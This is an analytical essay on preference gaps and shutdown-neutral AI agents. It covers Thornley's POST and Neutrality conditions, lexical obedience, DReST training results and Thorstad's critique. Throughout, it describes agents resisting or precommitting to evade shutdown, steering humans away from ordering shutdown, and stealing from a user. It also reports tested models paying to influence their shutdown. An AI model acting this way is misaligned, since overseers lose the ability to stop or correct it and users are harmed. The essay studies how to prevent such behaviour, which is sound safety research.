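McCarthy and Mikkola end their discussion with five possible responses to the theorem.

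- **Argue that one continuity condition is more plausible than the other.** They doubt that this can work in the abstract and think it would have to depend on what the preferences represent. In that form the response survives, as the contrast between partners' judgements and rough estimates suggests.
- **Develop parallel theories, one for each condition, and see which conclusions depend on the choice.** This is good advice for applied work. No finite record of choices can separate the two conditions, so a prediction that needs one in particular deserves suspicion. It doesn't settle what rationality requires.
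- **Choose the condition with the more convenient representation theorems.** Evren's model shows how useful this can be, but convenience is no evidence that rational agents satisfy the condition.
- **Change how strict and weak preference are related.** This blocks the argument, but an agent whose strict preferences stay the same is still just as sensitive to tiny changes in the odds.
- **Accept both conditions, and conclude that rational preferences are complete or that independence is false.** Rejecting independence doesn't help, since the theorem holds without it. Accepting completeness is reasonable where both conditions are compelling, most clearly when the options differ only in goods that the agent already trades against each other. But few people expected gaps there in the first place.

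## What the designer of an agent with preference gaps must give up

A designer who deliberately gives an agent preference gaps can choose which axiom it will violate. Thornley's plan for agents that do not resist shutdown is a worked-out example. The paper's abstract, as revised in July 2026, describes the goal as an agent that maximises expected utility while "ignoring the probability distribution over trajectory-lengths".

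### Gaps between trajectories of different lengths

A trajectory is one possible life of the agent, and its length is the number of timesteps before shutdown. The plan's central condition is called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST:

- "The agent has a preference between many pairs of same-length trajectories."
- "The agent lacks a preference between every pair of different-length trajectories."

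No amount of sweetening closes these gaps. An agent that wants paperclips still has no preference between a shorter trajectory and a longer one with a million times as many paperclips, because the two differ in length.

As long as the agent knows exactly when shutdown will come, its designer can adopt POST without giving up anything, because both continuity conditions can still hold. Trajectory lengths are whole numbers of timesteps, so the trajectories of each length form a separate piece of the space, as in the example of an agent that ranks numbers within two intervals but not across them.

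Outside training, an agent rarely knows when it will be shut down, so it chooses between lotteries over trajectories. We can move from a guaranteed short trajectory to a guaranteed long one by changing the probabilities gradually, so the space of lotteries is connected. An agent with preference gaps therefore has to violate one of the continuity conditions, and dropping independence alone is not enough.

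The examples below use two short trajectories, s0 and s1, with utilities 0 and 1, and three long ones, l0, l1 and l2, with utilities 0, 1 and 10.

Thornley extends POST to lotteries with a condition called POSL: "The agent has preferences only between same-length lotteries." Two lotteries are same-length if they give positive probability to exactly the same lengths, even if the probabilities differ. So ½s1 + ½l1 and 0.9s0 + 0.1l0 are same-length, but s1 and ½s1 + ½l1 are not.

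POSL violates the strong Archimedean condition. The agent prefers s1 to s0, but it has no preference between s0 and a lottery that gives l1 with a one-in-a-billion chance and s1 otherwise. Thornley thinks a competent agent will never face this choice, because an agent that gives some length zero probability could never raise that probability by conditioning on evidence, and would bet against that length at any odds. So in practice every option gives every length some chance, which makes all the options same-length lotteries.

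Thornley also derives POSL from POST and three further conditions. Under Negative Dominance, an agent prefers one lottery to another only if it prefers some possible trajectory of the first to some possible trajectory of the second. Acyclicity rules out preferences that run in a circle. Non-Arbitrariness applies to lotteries that share some but not all lengths. If the agent has a preference between any two of these, then for some ε > 0 it must prefer one option to another whenever the first gives a preferred trajectory with probability at least 1 − ε and never gives a dispreferred one. Thornley then constructs a circle of six options, each of which beats the next in two of three equally likely cases and differs from it in length in the third.

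Non-Arbitrariness is the easiest of the three to doubt, because it depends on how likely the better trajectory is but not on how much better it is.

### Two ways to keep independence

The simplest way to keep independence is to let the agent compare two lotteries only when they have the same probability distribution over lengths, and to rank those lotteries by expected utility. Lotteries then fall into separate classes, with comparisons only within each class, so the preferences satisfy independence and violate only the strong Archimedean condition.

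Unfortunately, resisting shutdown means changing the probabilities of different lengths, and this agent makes no comparisons when they change. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent that wants paperclips can allow or resist shutdown:

| | Short trajectory | Long trajectory | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 90% chance, 1 paperclip | 10% chance, 3 paperclips | 1.2 |
| Resist | 10% chance, 0 paperclips | 90% chance, 2 paperclips | 1.8 |

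Resisting shutdown produces one fewer paperclip at either trajectory length but makes the long trajectory much more likely. An agent that maximises expected paperclips therefore resists. An agent that compares two lotteries only when the probability of each length is the same in both has no preference here, so it may do either, and people can't rely on it to allow shutdown.

A second way is to use a panel of utility functions that agree about trajectories of the same length but disagree about how much a long trajectory is worth. Each function adds a number k, between −11 and 11, to the utility of every long trajectory. This range is wide enough to create a preference gap between every short trajectory and every long one, so POST holds. As before, the weak and strict unanimity rules both satisfy independence, and each violates one kind of continuity.

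This agent shows some restraint. Suppose it can pay one unit of utility, whatever the length, to shift probability between s0 and l0. It prefers not to pay if the shift is less than one eleventh, about 9 percentage points, because then even the function most in favour of the shift counts it as a loss. For larger shifts there is a gap, and the agent may pay. So it refuses to pay for small changes in its chance of shutdown, but not for the large ones that matter most. (It has preferences between some lotteries that share only some lengths, so it violates POSL.)

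### Preferring what is better at each length

Thornley wants the agent to refuse in every such case, and so adds a condition called Neutrality. Given two same-length lotteries X and Y, the agent reliably chooses X if X is at least as good as Y conditional on each possible length and better conditional on at least one. In the paperclip example, allowing shutdown gives 1 rather than 0 paperclips if the trajectory is short, and 3 rather than 2 if it is long. So the agent allows shutdown, however much resisting would raise its chance of a long trajectory.

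The argument for Neutrality starts from the principle that an agent that lacks a preference between several lotteries should prefer not to give anything up to shift probability between them. Thornley illustrates this with an ice cream shop where a wheel decides which flavour you get. If you have no preference between any of the flavours, it would be odd to pay the seller a dollar to bias the wheel towards a flavour of your choice. By POSL, an agent lacks a preference between lotteries of different lengths, so it should not give anything up to shift probability between lengths.

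Thornley needs two more assumptions to conclude that the agent never resists shutdown. The first is that the agent chooses at random among the options to which it prefers no other. The second is that for every way of resisting shutdown, there is a way of allowing it that ranks higher under Neutrality. Thornley argues that this is almost always true, because resisting takes time and energy that the agent could use to pursue its goals.

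An agent might still prevent its own shutdown in some cases. It might build a factory on top of its shutdown button because that is the most convenient site. Surviving after an attempt to resist might also be evidence that the agent is powerful. If the agent therefore expects 10 paperclips on the long trajectory if it resists and only 2 if it doesn't, resisting is better at that length, and Neutrality does not settle the choice.

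### Why independence fails

Neutrality resembles the weak unanimity rule, with each length in place of a partner. But each length's score is an average over only the trajectories of that length. Mixing two lotteries with the same third one can change these averages by different amounts.

Let X = ½s1 + ½l1 and Y = 0.9s0 + 0.1l0. X averages 1 at both lengths and Y averages 0, so the agent prefers X. Now mix each half-and-half with l2:

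| | Average if short | Average if long |
|---|---|---|
| ½X + ½l2 | 1 | (0.25·1 + 0.5·10)/0.75 = 7 |
| ½Y + ½l2 | 0 | (0.05·0 + 0.5·10)/0.55 ≈ 9.09 |

The mixture with X is now better only if the trajectory is short, so it is no longer preferred under Neutrality. Both mixtures contain the same 50% chance of l2, but Y adds hardly any ordinary long trajectories, while X adds many, which lower its mixture's average across long trajectories.

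This becomes a full reversal if s1 replaces s0 in Y, so that the two lotteries tie when the trajectory is short. X is still better before mixing, because its long average is 1 rather than 0. After mixing, the long averages are again 7 and 9.09 and the short averages are still equal, so Neutrality requires the agent to prefer the mixture without X. No agent with these preferences within each length can satisfy both Neutrality and independence. Thornley acknowledges the conflict and proves it with a similar example.

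The violation affects behaviour when an agent can make plans before it learns something. In a case Thornley adapts from Soares and colleagues, an agent will face one of two situations, each with a 50% chance. In the first, it gets a long trajectory worth $2. In the second, it will probably be shut down early, which gives it a 40% chance overall of a short trajectory worth $2 and a 10% chance of a long one worth $5. Before learning which situation it faces, the agent can build a robot that resists shutdown only in the second, which swaps the 40% and the 10%. The average value of the short trajectories stays at $2 and that of the long ones rises from $2.50 to about $3.33, so Neutrality requires the agent to build the robot if building it is free. Yet if the agent waited until it knew which situation it faced, it would refuse to pay for resistance in either one.

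If the robot costs $1 at the start, building it lowers both averages, so the agent does not build it. Thornley expects such commitments to use up resources in practice, and expects those that use the least to be easy to notice, because a neutral agent has no reason to spend more on secrecy just to avoid an early shutdown. This is plausible for robots, but a commitment made through scheduled code can take very few resources.

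### Neutrality+ and the axioms behind it

Neutrality leaves many ordinary choices open. For example, an investment that pays off only if the agent keeps running is worse at short lengths and better at long ones. Thornley therefore derives a stronger rule, Neutrality+. Write Xᵢ for lottery X conditional on length i, and uᵢ for the agent's utility function over lotteries of that length. If X and Y give positive probability to the same finite set of lengths, and

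Σᵢ uᵢ(Xᵢ) > Σᵢ uᵢ(Yᵢ),

then the agent reliably chooses X over Y. The probabilities of the lengths do not appear in the formula.

In the January 2026 version of the paper, the derivation assumes Neutrality and four other things:

- Within each length, preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms: completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity.
- Weak preference is transitive over all lotteries.
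- Differences in utility at lengths l and m are equal, so that u_l(X_l) − u_l(Y_l) = u_m(X_m) − u_m(Y_m), exactly when the agent is indifferent between ½X_l + ½Y_m and ½Y_l + ½X_m. This condition, the Ramsey Yardstick, puts the utilities on a common scale.
- If X and Y give each length the same probability, the agent is indifferent between them exactly when it is indifferent between their mixtures with any third lottery Z in the same proportion. Thornley calls this Indifference Between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries.

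The proposal rejects completeness over all lotteries, and it rejects independence in general.

Neutrality+ reverses preferences in the same way as Neutrality. In the first example, X scores 1 + 1 = 2 and Y scores 0, so the agent prefers X. After each is mixed with l2, the mixture with X scores 8 and the mixture with Y scores about 9.09, so the agent prefers the mixture with Y.

The last assumption on the list is also too strong as worded, because Neutrality+ contradicts it. Let X be ½s1 + ½l0 and Y be ½s0 + ½l1. Both score 1, so the agent is indifferent between them by the Ramsey Yardstick. Now mix each half-and-half with l0. The first mixture still scores 1, but the second scores only ⅓, because l1 now has only a third of the mixture's probability on long trajectories. Neutrality+ requires the agent to prefer the first mixture, while the assumption requires indifference. The assumption can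 be restricted to cases where Z shares no lengths with X and Y, or gives each length the same probability as they do. The proof needs only these cases, and they create no conflict with Neutrality+.

Neutrality+ also makes preferences complete among same-length lotteries. If Thornley is right that competent agents only choose between such lotteries, a deployed agent will have no preference gaps among its actual options. Thornley writes that incomplete preferences play "a vital but indirect role". Training on choices with gaps teaches the agent to ignore the probabilities of different lengths, and it continues to ignore them in choices without gaps.

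The agent can have preference gaps without contradicting the completeness theorems. The lotteries that give every length a positive probability form a connected space. On that space, Neutrality+ is complete and continuous, but the agent gives up independence. The preference gaps and discontinuities both occur at the edge of the space, where the probability of some length reaches zero.

Mixing X = ½s1 + ½l1 with s1 and comparing the result with Y = 0.9s0 + 0.1l0 shows a jump. Any mixture with some chance of X averages 1 at both lengths, and the agent prefers it to Y. But s1 alone has no long trajectories, so by POSL the agent has no preference between s1 and Y. Mixture continuity therefore fails.

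The agent can also give great weight to very unlikely outcomes. Suppose a long trajectory has a one-in-a-billion chance whatever the agent does. The agent prefers s0 if short and l2 if long to s1 if short and l1 if long, because their total utilities are 10 and 2. So it gives up an almost certain gain of 1 for a one-in-a-billion chance of gaining 9. Thornley points out that designers can prevent this by scaling the utility functions so that the agent acts as if the lengths had whatever probabilities the designers choose. But training fixes the scales, while the real probabilities vary between situations.

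### Putting obedience first

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) gives up the Archimedean property instead. It models a robot that learns what a human wants from their preferences, where each available act comes with a shutdown instruction. If preferences about the instruction and the task are independent, the robot's utility is the sum of a value for the instruction and a value for the task. Any finite value for obedience can then be too low. For example, the robot will evade shutdown if obeying is worth 100 and evading gains 101 on the task.

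Benavoli and colleagues therefore give lexical priority to obeying the instruction, whatever the human asks for, so that no gain on the task can outweigh disobedience. This ranking need not have gaps. The incomplete preferences in their title are the human's. Someone choosing between two answers they cannot compare may choose differently on different days, and a robot that assumes complete preferences will mistake this for irrationality.

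Lexical priority works well when the robot knows the results of its acts, but it is harder to apply when those results are uncertain. Like the doctor who always puts the chance of survival first, the robot will give up any amount of useful work to reduce the chance of disobedience by one in a billion. Treating very small differences as ties would help, but many small differences can add up to a large one, so the ties would not be transitive. The priority must also cover attempts to influence the human before they give any instruction, because otherwise the robot could obey every instruction and still make sure that nobody tells it to shut down.

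### The exits compared

| Exit | Kept | Lost | When the agent can change its chance of shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single utility function | Completeness, independence, all continuity conditions | All gaps, and so POST | It pays to delay or hasten shutdown whenever this raises expected utility |
| Compare only lotteries with equal chances of each length | Independence, mixture continuity, standard Archimedean condition | Strong Archimedean condition | It has no preference and may pay or not |
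| Panel that disagrees about long trajectories, weak rule | Independence, mixture continuity | Both Archimedean conditions | It refuses to pay for small shifts but may pay for large ones |
| The same panel, strict rule | Independence, strong Archimedean condition | Mixture continuity | Much the same as under the weak rule |
| POSL with Neutrality+ | Transitivity, standard Archimedean condition | Independence, mixture continuity, strong Archimedean condition | It refuses to pay a cost at every length, but may commit itself in advance |
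| Lexical priority for shutdown instructions | Independence, and completeness if wanted | All continuity conditions, and POST | It obeys at any cost to the task |

The agent that most consistently refuses to sacrifice anything to change its chance of shutdown also violates the most axioms, because Neutrality is incompatible with independence. A designer who wants to keep independence has to accept an agent that sometimes makes such sacrifices.

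### What a trained agent can satisfy

Thornley's behavioural definition of preference requires the agent to choose the same option every time. A neural network usually gives every option some chance, so in practice we need a threshold, such as counting the agent as preferring X to Y if it chooses X more than 99% of the time. If its choice probabilities vary smoothly with the options, strict preference then meets the open condition, because an agent that chooses X over Y 99.5% of the time also chooses every option close enough to X over Y more than 99% of the time. By Schmeidler's theorem, the closed condition must then fail if the agent's preferences are transitive and have gaps, and we use the standard definition of strict preference.

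A noisy agent with a single utility function can appear to have preference gaps. Suppose it chooses X over Y with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is X's advantage in utility. It passes the 99% threshold only when d is above about 4.6. Smaller differences count as gaps by the sweetening test, because the agent still chooses at random after a mild improvement. Random choice that survives mild sweetening is therefore weak evidence for POST. Testers need to make one trajectory enormously better and check that the agent still chooses at random.

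Smoothness creates a further problem for the designer, because it puts POST and Neutrality in conflict. Compare these two lotteries for a small ε:

- Allow: (1 − ε)s1 + εl1
- Resist: εs0 + (1 − ε)l0

Allowing shutdown is better by 1 at both lengths, so Neutrality requires the agent to choose it reliably for every positive ε. As ε shrinks to zero, the options approach s1 and l0, so by smoothness an agent that allows shutdown more than 99% of the time for every positive ε must choose s1 over l0 at least 99% of the time. But POST requires a random choice between s1 and l0, because they have different lengths.

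So Neutrality must fail for some lotteries close to certainty, where resistance would turn an almost certain early shutdown into an almost certain late one. Training may confine the failure to extremely small values of ε, since a smooth function can be very steep. A language model might also treat "certain" and "99.9%" very differently. Still, training an agent to choose at random between sure trajectories could make it less reliable when the trajectories are only nearly sure, which is worth testing.

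### Training results

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, train agents to satisfy POST with a reward called DReST. The agent goes through the same environment many times without being able to observe its earlier choices. On run i, the reward for collecting a coin of value c is

λ^(a − (i−1)/k) · c/m,

where λ is between 0 and 1, a is the number of earlier runs with the same length, k is the number of available lengths, and m is the most the agent could collect at that length. With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, repeating the first run's length on the second run multiplies the reward by about 0.95, and switching multiplies it by about 1.05. Since the agent cannot remember what it did, its best policy is to choose a length at random and then collect as much as it can.

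The first tests used gridworlds, small boards on which an agent collects coins and can press a button that delays shutdown. Cullen and colleagues measured neutrality by how randomly an agent chose the length of its run, where 1 is a fair coin toss between two lengths. On boards not seen in training, DReST agents scored about 0.75 and 0.77 with two standard training algorithms, while agents with an ordinary reward scored 0. The DReST agents also collected a larger share of the coins available at their chosen length, about 74% compared with 67% and 64%.

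An October 2026 update of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* replaced earlier results for language models, which were partly due to the order of the answer options. In the new experiments, four models with 8 to 20 billion parameters reached neutrality of 0.65 to 0.88 after DReST training, compared with at most 0.06 after ordinary training. The DReST-trained models still almost always chose the best option at each length.

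The update also tested Neutrality itself on prompts unlike those in training. In one, a model can raise its chance of a late shutdown from 35% to 75%. A neutral agent would decline, because the change lowers its score from 3 to 1 if shutdown is early and from 9 to 7 if it is late, even though it raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5.

| Model | Pays to influence shutdown after ordinary training | After DReST training |
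|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.0% | 67.7% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4% | 93.4% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1% | 66.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4% | 75.4% |

DReST moved all four models in the right direction, but they still paid in most cases. When the gain in expected score was small, the share of cases in which they paid fell to between 45% and 73% after DReST. Two of the models then paid less than half the time, which adding noise to their earlier choices would not produce. So the models learned something that carries over from POST to Neutrality, but choosing at random between sure trajectories is clearly not enough to make a model neutral about lotteries.

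### The price in performance

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) compares a neutral agent to someone who argues that you shouldn't pay taxes because, whether or not you go to jail, you would rather have kept the money. This person ignores that paying makes jail less likely. A neutral agent likewise ignores that its actions can lengthen its trajectory, even when it could do more good with more time. In a gridworld where pressing a delay button gives access to more coins, a neutral agent presses it only half the time. Thorstad points out that we can make the loss as large as we like by adding coins to the longer route.

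Thornley rejects the charge of bad reasoning. The tax dodger's argument fails because the tax dodger prefers paying and staying free to not paying and going to jail. A POST agent has no corresponding preference for a long trajectory over a short one, so it is not overlooking anything it cares about.

But the user may well care, and Thornley gives an example that supports Thorstad's complaint. An agent can earn its user $1 by working or $2 by stealing. If it is still running afterwards, it will earn another $100. The chance of that is 99% if it works and 1% if it steals. A neutral agent steals, because stealing earns more both if it is shut down ($2 rather than $1) and if it keeps running ($102 rather than $101). The user can expect about $100 if the agent works and $3 if it steals.

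Thornley replies that people can shut down such an agent and retrain it to disvalue theft, after which it prefers to work at both lengths. Retraining fixes bad behaviour that someone notices in time, but it doesn't remove the loss when the honest way to earn more is to keep running for longer, as in Thorstad's gridworld. That loss arises only when the agent's choices affect its chance of shutdown. When they don't, a neutral agent whose utilities have suitable scales does as well as an expected utility maximiser and can make long-term investments in the same way.

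Thorstad also doubts that neutrality is worth what the designer gives up for it, because he thinks the standard arguments that dangerous agents would be hard to shut down rely on unsupported assumptions. But a designer can choose which agents to make neutral. An agent that does short, supervised tasks has few legitimate reasons to extend its own running time, so the designer gives up little by making it neutral. For an agent that has to keep a power grid or a hospital running, staying in operation is a large part of the job, so the designer could give up a great deal.
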